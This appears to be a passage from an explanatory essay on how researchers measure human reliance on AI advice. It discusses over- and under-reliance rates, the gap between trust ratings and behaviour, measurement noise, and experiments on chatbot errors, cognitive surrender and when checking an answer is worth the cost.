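Other experiments also show why both rates matter. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that showed only the important features, but lowered relative self-reliance by somewhere between 1 and 25% compared with no explanation. A researcher who reported only how often people correctly switched to the AI's answer would call this an improvement and miss the increase in over-reliance. Both changes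 would occur if the examples made people more willing to follow the AI, whether or not its advice was right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with a single score for appropriate reliance. Adding explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI was not detectably different when the AI was right than when it was wrong. People correctly overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Such a score can rise just because people follow the AI more, as long as the AI is usually right when they disagree with it.

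Researchers who use the dominance scheme report odds ratios, which are harder to read. To measure an AI's overall effect, they divide the odds of a mistake without it by the odds of a mistake with it. Ana's odds are 30 to 70 without the AI and 15 to 85 with it, which gives (30/70)/(15/85), or about 2.4. A value above 1 means that the AI helped, but it doesn't show that people can tell good advice from bad, because always following the AI would give 1.7 and Ben's random switching would give 1.4.

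The schemes can also give results that seem to conflict on the same data. In the experiment on explanation styles, explanations that used examples clearly raised relative AI reliance compared with other explanations, but the evidence was too weak to show whether the AI had positive dominance over the people who saw them. These results can be compatible, because one group may accept more right corrections than another and still reject about as many as it accepts.

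### What to ask for when a study reports a rate

Of the 13 papers that reported over-reliance, five didn't report under-reliance, although one of those five did report relative AI reliance. A low over-reliance rate alone doesn't show whether someone spots the AI's mistakes or rejects nearly all its advice. Reporting both rates helps, but readers need more information to judge whether people relied on the AI too much.

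The four counts in Ana's grid (both right, only the person right, only the AI right, both wrong) are the most useful figures a study can add. Together with relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, they let a reader calculate every other metric in this section's examples, including how the person would have scored by copying the AI. With only the 55%, a reader can't tell whether Ana made 11 new mistakes or 3.

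Researchers who show the advice straight away don't know what people would have answered without it, but they can ask a separate group to answer the same questions alone. Suppose the AI gets 20 questions wrong. If the group without advice gets 8 of them wrong (40%) and people with advice get 11 wrong (55%), the advice accounts for 15 of the 55 percentage points. Schemmer and colleagues suggest another method, which is to train a statistical model on unaided answers and use it to predict what each person would have said.

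Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people may stick to an answer they have already given, which could explain why so few of their participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. An over-reliance rate from such an experiment may therefore be lower than the rate among people who see the AI's answer first.

The AI in the hotel experiment was right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers showed participants 16 reviews on which it was right only 8 times, so that people would see enough wrong advice to measure. Ignoring the AI was sensible on those 16 reviews, because people were right about 55% of the time on their own and the AI was right 50% of the time, but it would be a bad policy on ordinary reviews. If people had accepted advice at the same rates from an AI that was right 86% of the time, and its mistakes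 were unrelated to theirs, they would have scored about 65%, compared with 86% if they had always copied the AI.

In that experiment, half of the 16 reviews came with wrong advice, and a typical participant was right at first on only about four of those. One decision could therefore change that person's relative self-reliance by 25 points. Averages over 100 people are much steadier, but a ranking of individuals by this score mostly reflects luck. The problem is worse when the AI is rarely wrong, because people then need many more trials to see the same amount of wrong advice.

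A person can tell right advice from wrong only if something distinguishes them, such as the handwriting on Ana's invoices. If nothing does, low relative self-reliance may result from the best available policy. Schemmer and colleagues' participants saw no figure for the AI's accuracy and got feedback on only two practice reviews, so they had little besides the text to judge the advice by. Participants' background also matters. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed studied laypeople or crowd workers, who may lack the knowledge a professional would use to catch a mistake.

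Ibrahim and colleagues looked for over-reliance in 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents. Three language models labeled each report, and it counted as over-reliance only if all three agreed that people had relied on the AI without adequately checking or supervising it. One of the researchers validated the labels. The number of such incidents has grown as companies have deployed more AI. These reports are good evidence that unchecked AI advice can do serious harm, but they can't show how common over-reliance is, because nobody files a report when someone accepts an AI's answer without checking it and the answer is right.

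## Checking whether trust, preference and behaviour agree

Researchers can check whether trust, preference and behaviour agree by taking several measurements from the same people. If all three reflected the same thing, people who scored high on one measurement would score high on the others. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this kind of check in 2015 and found that most people who were equally confident in a model and a human still bet on the human.

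Researchers usually summarise such a check with a correlation. At 0, a person's trust rating doesn't help predict how much they rely on the AI, and at 1 the two rise together perfectly. Values in between are easy to overrate. Suppose a researcher picks two people and guesses that the one with the higher trust rating also relies on the AI more. If both measurements follow bell curves, the guess is right 56% of the time when the correlation is 0.2, 67% at 0.5, and 80% at 0.8, compared with 50% for a random guess.

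### Preferring a human and following the AI anyway

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, ran two studies in which people forecast geopolitical events with advice. People said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics. In the second study, they preferred a mixture of the two to either alone. But these preferences didn't affect how much the advice persuaded them. People responded more to how far the advice was from their own forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

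Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, reported a similar result in 2026 from three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. According to Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report, most participants preferred advice from a human to advice from an AI, but they took the AI's advice into account as much as the human's. Participants first stated their preference, then made an investment decision with real money at stake. They then saw a recommendation from an adviser assigned at random and could change their decision.

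The researchers compare this mismatch between preference and behaviour to learning styles. Someone may want a human adviser but still be influenced by an AI, just as someone may prefer watching videos but learn more from reading. The researchers also point out that disliking AI doesn't protect people from its mistakes.

Two earlier reports, probably from the same project, give more detail. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a 2023 research poster by Musso and Kappes, describes two experiments, with 138 and 578 people. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), then invested over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. The average preference in the first experiment was 56.78, and the average weight of advice was 0.43. The weights for human and AI advice did not detectably differ in either experiment.

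An average of 57 is only 7 points from indifference, so even if preference affected behaviour strongly, the resulting gap would be small. Suppose that people who strongly prefer a human give human advice 0.4 more weight than AI advice, people who strongly prefer an AI do the reverse, and everyone else falls on a straight line between them. An average preference of 57 would then produce a gap of about 0.05. If people's average weights typically differ by 0.25, a comparison of two groups of 69 would usually miss that gap, while a comparison of two groups of 289 would detect it about three times in four. An analysis of all 1,250 people would almost always detect it, so the 2026 result is much better evidence than the first experiment.

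An average also doesn't show whether the people with the strongest preferences acted on them. In the poster, participants who strongly preferred humans gave more weight to human advice, and those who strongly preferred AI gave more weight to AI advice. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference abstract covering 716 participants, repeats this finding but also suggests that preference and advice-taking are independent. These claims contradict each other, and the results fit better with a weak relationship that appears only among people with strong preferences.

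Other researchers have found that people's behaviour does follow the label on the advice. For a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Roberts gave 384 people investment advice in a judge–advisor design, and they put more weight on advice labelled as coming from a human. This difference appeared only when the advice was to invest less than the person had planned. Roberts hadn't predicted that pattern, so it needs replicating, but it shows how averaging over advice to invest more and advice to invest less could hide a difference.

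People's stated preferences also depend on the topic. *Me vs. the machine?* reports the preferences of 283 people on ten topics, using the same 0–100 scale as Musso. The average score was 62.87, in favour of humans, but the score for technology and software was 46.08, slightly in favour of AI. People most wanted a human for dating and relationships. An overall preference score is therefore a poor guide to what someone will do with advice about one topic.

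### Trust ratings and reliance

The correlations reported so far for ratings of AI are modest. Colombatto and Fleming found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 between two ratings that each person gave in the same sitting. A rating and a behaviour have less in common than two ratings do, so there is little reason to expect a higher correlation between them.

Of the 22 papers on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings as well as records of behaviour. Eight asked about confidence, five used a trust-in-automation questionnaire, and four asked about perceived trust in some other way. Raees and Papangelis conclude that high trust doesn't necessarily show that people rely on an AI when they should. They base this on reasoning and individual papers, not on a pooled correlation, so their review doesn't show how weak the relationship is.

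Part of their reasoning is that people may trust a system because it agrees with them. Suppose an AI reproduces all of Ana's judgements about invoices, including the 30 out of 100 that she gets wrong. She would probably give it a high trust rating, but its advice would be useless to her, and she would never have to decide whether to follow it, because they would never disagree.

Reliance can also be high when trust is low, as with the students who had no teaching assistant to ask at two in the morning. A researcher studying whether trust affects reliance should therefore give people a real alternative, such as checking the answer or asking someone else. Without one, trust would predict little about reliance, even if it were measured perfectly.

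Whether trust and reliance agree also depends on whether researchers compare different people or the same person's responses to different AIs. In this made-up example, Ana and Ben each use two AI systems:

| | Trust rating (1–7) | Share of disagreements in which they switch |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, better AI | 6 | 50% |
| Ana, worse AI | 4 | 30% |
| Ben, better AI | 3 | 80% |
| Ben, worse AI | 1 | 60% |

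Ana and Ben each trust the better AI more and follow it more. But Ana gives higher ratings than Ben and switches less often, perhaps because she knows more about invoices. The correlation across all four rows is therefore about −0.4, so trust seems to make people rely on AI less, even though each person relies more on the AI they trust more.

Many experiments show each participant only one AI, so their correlations can only compare different people. That may be why players who trusted the AI more tended to rely on it less in the restaurant game, where self-confidence affected both trust and reliance. When researchers vary the AI instead, ratings and behaviour agree better, as in the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues.

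*Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, describes a retirement-investment task in which people's use of the AI's advice depended on how much they trusted the firm that provided it and how expert they thought it was. The review adds that people take more advice from advisers they consider expert, whether human or AI. Researchers who ask only about trust in the software may miss the role of trust in the firm and conclude that trust has no effect.

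### Keeping an answer but losing confidence in it

People who keep their answer after seeing advice may still lose confidence in it, which neither the weight of advice nor the switch fraction records. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School reported such an effect in the journal *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026, from an experiment with 440 people. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes the procedure:

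1. The participant had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them.
2. The participant predicted how much the other player had given in return, and rated their own confidence in that prediction.
3. An estimate appeared, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had deliberately set it above or below the participant's prediction.
4. The participant made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

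Confidence was lower after the advice, and it fell most among people who rejected the advice.

This may seem odd, since people who reject advice have apparently decided that it is wrong. But it is what careful reasoning would produce. Suppose that Ana thinks an invoice is genuine, and an AI that is right on 70% of invoices says it is fraudulent. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to hers, her confidence should change like this:

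| Ana's confidence in "genuine" before the advice | Best answer after the advice | Confidence in that answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fraudulent | 61% |
| 80% | Genuine | 63% |
| 90% | Genuine | 79% |

If she starts at 60%, she should switch, and she will be about as sure of her new answer as she was of her old one. If she starts at 80%, she should keep her answer but be much less sure of it. So people who reasoned well would also lose more confidence when they rejected the advice than when they accepted it.

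The experiment can't show that this is what happened. It had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence may come from asking people twice. The people who rejected the advice probably started out more confident, and unusually high ratings tend to drop the second time because some of them were high by chance. People who changed their prediction were rating a different answer the second time, which makes their two ratings hard to compare. The advice contained no information about the other player, so it gave participants no reason to lose confidence, although they couldn't have known that.

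Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at *metacognitive sensitivity*, or how well a person's confidence tracks whether they are right. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The gap was smaller among people whose confidence tracked their accuracy poorly. Relying more on advice when unsure is a good rule only for people who tend to be unsure when they are wrong. To check whether someone is following the rule well, a researcher needs to know how accurate they are at each level of confidence, as well as whether they switched.

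### Changing one measurement without changing another

Researchers can also change the AI's design to test whether two measurements reflect the same thing. If trust and reliance were the same, a design that raised one would raise the other. Three well-known experiments tried different designs.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Some participants also saw the model's confidence in each prediction. These participants followed the model more when its confidence was high. The researchers called this trust calibration, although they measured behaviour and didn't ask people how much they trusted the model. Final decisions didn't become more accurate. The researchers suggested that people needed enough knowledge that the model lacked to correct its errors.

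Suppose an AI's confidence is high for 50 invoices and low for another 50. Ana uses this information perfectly, following the AI when its confidence is high and relying on her own judgement when it is low.

| | Right when the AI is confident | Right when the AI is unsure | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Ana, if she struggles with the same invoices | 45 | 30 | 75 |
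| Ana, if she struggles with different invoices | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Ana's rule, if she struggles with the same invoices | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Ana's rule, if she struggles with different invoices | 45 | 40 | 85 |

Her behaviour is the same in the last two rows, but it helps in only one of them. In the first case, a researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that showing confidence had no effect. Such displays may also have limits. Rechkemmer and Yin later found that high confidence scores raised people's estimates of a model's chance of being right but did not detectably raise their trust ratings.

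Explanations tend to change how much people rely on an AI without making them better at judging when to rely on it. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on LSAT questions and on two tasks where people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. People working with the AI sometimes did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

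Switching to the AI's answer more often can leave accuracy almost unchanged. In the earlier example of 100 invoices, if an explanation makes Ana switch in 70% of her disagreements with the AI instead of 60%, and she still can't tell right advice from wrong, her accuracy rises by one percentage point. This fits Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the LSAT data, in which the extra switching barely affected people's results.

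Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested *cognitive forcing* designs, which make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Depending on the design, people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, ask to see it, or wait for it. In the study, 199 people chose replacements for an ingredient in a meal. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. Choosing a design by user ratings would therefore have favoured one that led to more mistakes.

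The first of these designs is also the standard judge–advisor procedure, so researchers who use that procedure to measure over-reliance are also reducing it.

Later studies have generally supported cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis counted seven papers in which an intervention had a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five in which it had a negative influence, and six with no explicit effect. They list these as the most common:

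| Influence on appropriate reliance | What researchers changed or compared |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing; explanations that reason from a general rule; second opinions; the mental effort a task requires |
| Negative | Harder tasks; a poor first impression of the AI; self-assessment; knowledge of the subject |
| None | Explanations that use examples; explanations that show which features mattered; showing the AI's uncertainty |

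The table counts papers, so a small study has the same weight as a large one. Some entries, such as harder tasks, aren't interventions meant to help people use an AI better. The entry for showing uncertainty is based on one paper.

An entry of "none" can also hide opposite effects. Example-based explanations, for instance, had opposite effects on relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and a single score combining the two could show no change. Readers can therefore learn little from the entries about which measurement an intervention changed. Raees and Papangelis also note that researchers who try to make people think harder barely measure whether they do.

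### Weak correlations and noisy measurements

A weak correlation between trust and reliance doesn't prove that they are separate. Both measurements contain noise, such as careless answers and lucky guesses, and noise lowers the correlation between them even if the underlying quantities match perfectly. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measurement × reliability of the second)**

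Reliability here means the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between people. It ranges from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).

A switch fraction based on a few trials has low reliability. Suppose people's true tendency to switch averages 50% and typically varies by 15 percentage points from person to person. Each person's measured switch fraction also depends on the luck of which few disagreements they happened to see. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlations would be:

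| Disagreements per person | Reliability of the switch fraction | Observed correlation if the true one is 1 | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

With five disagreements per person, two measurements of the same thing would correlate at only about 0.5. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. In a study of 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.37.

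Labels add another kind of noise, since participants may not notice them. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a short nutrition text made no meaningful difference to how people rated it. Only about 42% of the people who read the labelled text reported that a source had been mentioned. If the label affected only those people, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations among them would appear as about 0.13 across everyone who read the labelled text. Unnoticed labels are less likely to explain the City St George's result, because participants there had just said which kind of adviser they preferred, but they could explain why other experiments found that a label had no effect.

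Preference and behaviour may also disagree because they are measured with different questions. People who state a preference between a human and an AI are comparing the two, but someone who has received a single recommendation only has to decide what to do with it. Ana may prefer her senior colleague to the AI and still follow the AI's advice when the colleague is away, because it is better than no advice. Musso similarly argues that advice-taking, unlike preference, doesn't reflect a relative judgement.

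This kind of mismatch may also explain some of the conflicting results on algorithm aversion. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets compare two areas of research. For forecasts based on facts about each case, such as a student's test scores, studies found that people preferred algorithms until they received feedback on the outcomes, and then preferred humans. For forecasts that continue a series of past values, such as monthly sales, studies had reported the reverse. But the first group of studies had measured preferences and the second had measured advice-taking, so Harvey and De Baets tested the second kind of forecast with a preference measure, to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the measure.

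There is a related mismatch between judging advice and having to use it. A meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separates studies in which people evaluate advice as bystanders from studies in which they must decide whether to follow it. A bystander who rates AI advice poorly faces no consequences for that rating, and may act differently when the decision is her own.

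Trust could also affect whether people check an AI's advice, a step that most experiments leave out. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, argue that researchers often mix up scepticism about a chatbot's answer, checking it against other sources, and relying on it. Suppose Ana distrusts an AI, phones the supplier to check its advice, finds that the AI was right and follows the advice. Ben trusts the AI and follows the same advice without phoning. Their trust ratings differ but their reliance is identical, even though Ana's distrust led her to check. An experiment that gives participants no way to check the advice would not detect this effect.

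### Telling noise from separate constructs

Researchers can estimate how much noise weakens a correlation by measuring each thing twice. They could give the trust questionnaire on two days, and compare each person's reliance on odd-numbered trials with their reliance on even-numbered ones. The 26 to 32 rounds in Musso's experiments would be enough for this. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, as in Spearman's formula, then estimates the true correlation.

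Suppose the observed correlation is 0.2. If the two measurements have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the true correlation is about 0.27, so noise isn't the main reason the observed correlation is low. If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.33, the true correlation is about 0.49, so the relationship could be fairly strong. When a study reports a weak correlation without either reliability, readers can't tell which of these is the case.

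To test whether mismatched questions explain the gap between preference and behaviour, researchers need to ask the same people both a general question and a specific one. Musso did something close to this and found that people's intention to take advice from a given source was a better predictor of how much advice they took than their preference between advisers. This supports the idea that some of the gap comes from asking the wrong question. But an intention to follow advice is almost a forecast of one's own behaviour, so it may predict well without revealing much about attitudes. Stating the intention beforehand may also lead people to act consistently with it.

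Musso's second experiment also found that different psychological factors predicted preferences and advice-taking. This is better evidence for separate constructs, because two noisy measures of the same thing should have the same predictors, though noise would weaken the associations. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers showed that each factor's effect on preference differed from its effect on advice-taking, since a factor can be statistically significant for one measure and narrowly miss significance for the other even when the two effects are nearly equal.

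The clearest evidence that two measurements disagree comes from changes that push them in opposite directions, because noise can shrink an effect but doesn't systematically reverse it. When Buçinca and colleagues made people think first, over-reliance fell and so did people's opinion of the system. If both changes are real, noise alone can't explain them. The result still doesn't show that trust and reliance can change separately, because people can dislike a tedious design without distrusting the AI behind it. A direct test would independently vary the AI's accuracy and the effort of using it, with the same people, and record their trust in the AI's answers, liking for the design and reliance. If effort changed reliance but not trust, and accuracy changed both, effort would be a cause of reliance that trust ratings miss.

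## Judging reliance on chatbots, whose accuracy varies by question

A researcher can judge a person's reliance on an invoice-sorting AI against a single accuracy figure, such as 80%. A chatbot has no comparable figure because people ask it about many subjects. It may be right 99% of the time about tax deadlines and 30% of the time about minor details in an old film, so its average accuracy depends on what people ask.

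Any figure for a chatbot's accuracy also goes out of date quickly. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) wanted to test people on questions from an existing data set that chatbots had answered badly. Newer models got most of those questions right, so the researchers had to write most of their own. The correct answer to one question also changed soon after the experiment, when Guyana overtook Suriname as the country with the most forest per person.

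A chatbot's wrong answers also tend to be as well written as its right ones. In the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, Monica drives a Toyota Aygo. When people asked one chatbot what she drives, it named a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her practical and resourceful nature.

But anyone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask again, try a different chatbot or search the web, so researchers also need to know whether people check when it is worth the effort.

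### A chatbot that was almost always wrong

The Fiat answer comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Some participants had access to the chatbot and the rest had no AI.

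Study 1a used the live chatbot, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later studies showed recorded answers. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". Participants saw this rule once in Study 2 and with every question in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it.

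| Study | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Right answers, no AI | Right answers, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

"I don't know" answers almost disappeared when people had the AI, falling most in Study 1b, from 44% to 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, the share of right answers was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it. Replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers could not by itself have lowered that share, so some people with the AI must have missed questions they would otherwise have got right.

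The scoring may exaggerate this loss. The answer key accepts "a car" for Monica's vehicle but not "a Fiat 500", so a vague guess counts as right. It also accepts green, brown or blue for the turtle. The researchers didn't record who looked things up elsewhere, which people without the AI had more reason to do.

Money made people ask the AI for advice less often, on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Their share of right answers rose by 5 to 7 percentage points in each study. Money was also expected to encourage people to say "I don't know", but less so when they had the AI. It did encourage people with the AI to say so in Studies 3 and 4, but none of the three studies found that the AI weakened the effect.

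Even so, people with the AI answered far too often. The figures for Study 3 imply that they lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without the AI. They would have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" every time.

### A chatbot that was right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also tested what happens when the chatbot is right. Their three experiments with 1,372 people used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

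Some participants could open a chatbot (GPT-4o) next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way. In Study 1 (359 participants), people opened it on just over half the puzzles.

| Study 1 | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
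| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone deliberately hands part of a task to a tool such as a calculator.

People who opened the chatbot followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. The chatbot didn't cause all of the mistakes people made when they followed its wrong answers, because people without it got 54% of the puzzles wrong, often by choosing the same tempting answers.

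Having the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. Their accuracy averaged 51% across the two cases, slightly better than with no chatbot, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to other chatbots, they would benefit from any that was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles. With one that was right on 95%, they would score about 69%, far below the 95% they would get by copying every answer, mostly because they so often left the chatbot unopened.

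The pattern held under time pressure. In Study 2, a 30-second limit lowered puzzle accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. With that limit, people who used the chatbot on two or more puzzles scored 71% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These are the shares of the chatbot's answers that people followed after opening it:

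| Study 3 | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Money and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

People given money and feedback followed more of the chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more reluctant to follow it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The combination probably also made people think harder, because this group did much better on the one puzzle without a chatbot (64% correct against 42%). When the chatbot was available and wrong, the group still got only 46% right.

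### What following a wrong answer shows

These experiments are good evidence that people often fail to notice a chatbot's mistakes, but they don't show that people are wrong to follow a chatbot on ordinary questions. As in the invoice example, following every answer can be the best policy for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. An experiment that showed her only the chatbot's mistakes wouldn't measure what she gained from its right answers.

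Marcoccia and colleagues' own materials show that how well copying a chatbot's answers works depends heavily on the chatbot. Copying the one in their experiment would have been the worst policy. In July 2026 they also put the six film questions to three newer models. All three got Monica's vehicle wrong, but by the researchers' scoring key, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got the other five right. Someone who copied its answers would have scored 83%, compared with 27.5% for people without AI.

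The fall in "I don't know" answers is also hard to interpret. Someone who has just read a right answer should stop saying "I don't know". The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so participants who thought the chatbot was usually right had good reason to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the chatbot can't have been sensible delegation, because it was so unreliable. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right.

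Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender isn't inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. They measure surrender as the gap in participants' accuracy between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong. A person can produce this gap by not thinking, or by deciding after some thought that the chatbot is more likely to be right than she is.

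### Whether confidence follows accuracy

A person who can't spot individual errors could still know roughly how often a chatbot is right on a given kind of question. In Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

| Study 2 | Average confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI, no money | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, money | 37.7 | 33% |
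| AI, money | 73.5 | 17% |

Without the AI, people's average confidence was close to their accuracy. With it, their confidence would have suited a chatbot that was right about three times in four. That may be a reasonable guess about chatbots in general, but it was far too high for these questions. (A rating of 76 on a slider isn't necessarily a claim to be right 76% of the time, but no reading of the scale would make it fit 10%.)

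In Shaw and Nave's third study, people rated their confidence on each puzzle. They were more confident on puzzles where they had access to the chatbot, and about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Still, among puzzles with the same kind of advice, a rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds that the person's answer was right.

Yazan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether people know which questions are hard for a chatbot. They asked 199 people to rate how difficult each question was for the chatbot. People were more likely to reject the chatbot's answer when they rated the question as harder, whether the answer was right or wrong. This helped them when the chatbot was wrong but hurt them more when it was right, so their answers were slightly less accurate overall on questions they rated harder. People gave these ratings after answering, and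 some had already looked up the answer. That should have made the ratings more accurate, so people's advance guesses may be even worse.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite other research suggesting that people struggle to predict where a language model will fail from where it has succeeded. One likely reason is that people judge a question's difficulty by how hard it would be for a person. Someone who has just watched a film can say what colour a turtle in it was, but a chatbot that has learned mostly from text may have no way to know.

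### When an answer is worth checking

Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and acting on a wrong answer costs Ana $100. If she never checks, mistakes cost her an average of $5 per answer. A check that catches every error is therefore worth making if it costs less than $5, including her time. In general, a check is worthwhile if

**cost of the check < chance that the answer is wrong × cost of a wrong answer × share of errors the check catches**

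If Ana's check catches only half of the errors, it is worth at most $2.50. A web search may catch few errors if the chatbot got them from the same websites.

A chatbot's chance of error varies by question, so its average accuracy can mislead a user. Suppose Ana asks 100 questions. The chatbot is right 99% of the time on 80 of them and 79% of the time on the other 20, which averages 95%. Checking an answer costs $6 and catches any error.

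| What Ana does | Cost of checks | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Checks everything | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| Checks 20 questions at random | $120 | $400 | $520 |
| Checks the 20 hard questions | $120 | $80 | $200 |

Judging by the average, she should never check, because a check costs $6 and prevents an average loss of only $5. But if she knows which questions are hard, checking those saves her $300. Checking the same number at random is slightly worse than not checking at all.

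Ana can also use her own answer to decide what to check. Suppose a question has two options, she is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's. When they agree, the chance that the chatbot is wrong is about 1.3%, so a check is worth at most $1.30. When they disagree, that chance is about 17%, so a check is worth up to $17. This works only if she answers before reading the chatbot's answer.

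The rule also explains why people might not check answers in an experiment. In Marcoccia and colleagues' studies with money at stake, a wrong answer left a participant 20 cents worse off than a right one. If she believed that the chatbot was right 95% of the time, a check was worth at most 1 cent to her, or three seconds of work at $12 an hour. Not checking was sensible given that belief, and her mistake was overestimating the chatbot's accuracy. She might check more carefully if she were asking about a contract.

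### Who checks, and whether warmth matters

Yazan and colleagues asked participants six multiple-choice questions with four options each and paid them 10 pence per right answer. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed them an answer to each question, which was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could check the answers by searching the web or using any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

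Most people either always checked or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 didn't do so for any. The other 54 did so for some questions, although 115 said afterwards that they checked only in certain cases, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have checked with another AI tool instead. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources.

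Checking everything a chatbot says is hardly practical in ordinary use. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

How much checking helped is also unclear. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites made no detectable difference to accuracy. The researchers suggest that people had already settled on the chatbot's answer and treated one agreeing source as enough. People who tended to consult other AI tools scored higher, so the researchers suggest verifying answers with a second AI. But people didn't do better on the questions where they consulted other AI tools more than usual, so those who use several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of task.

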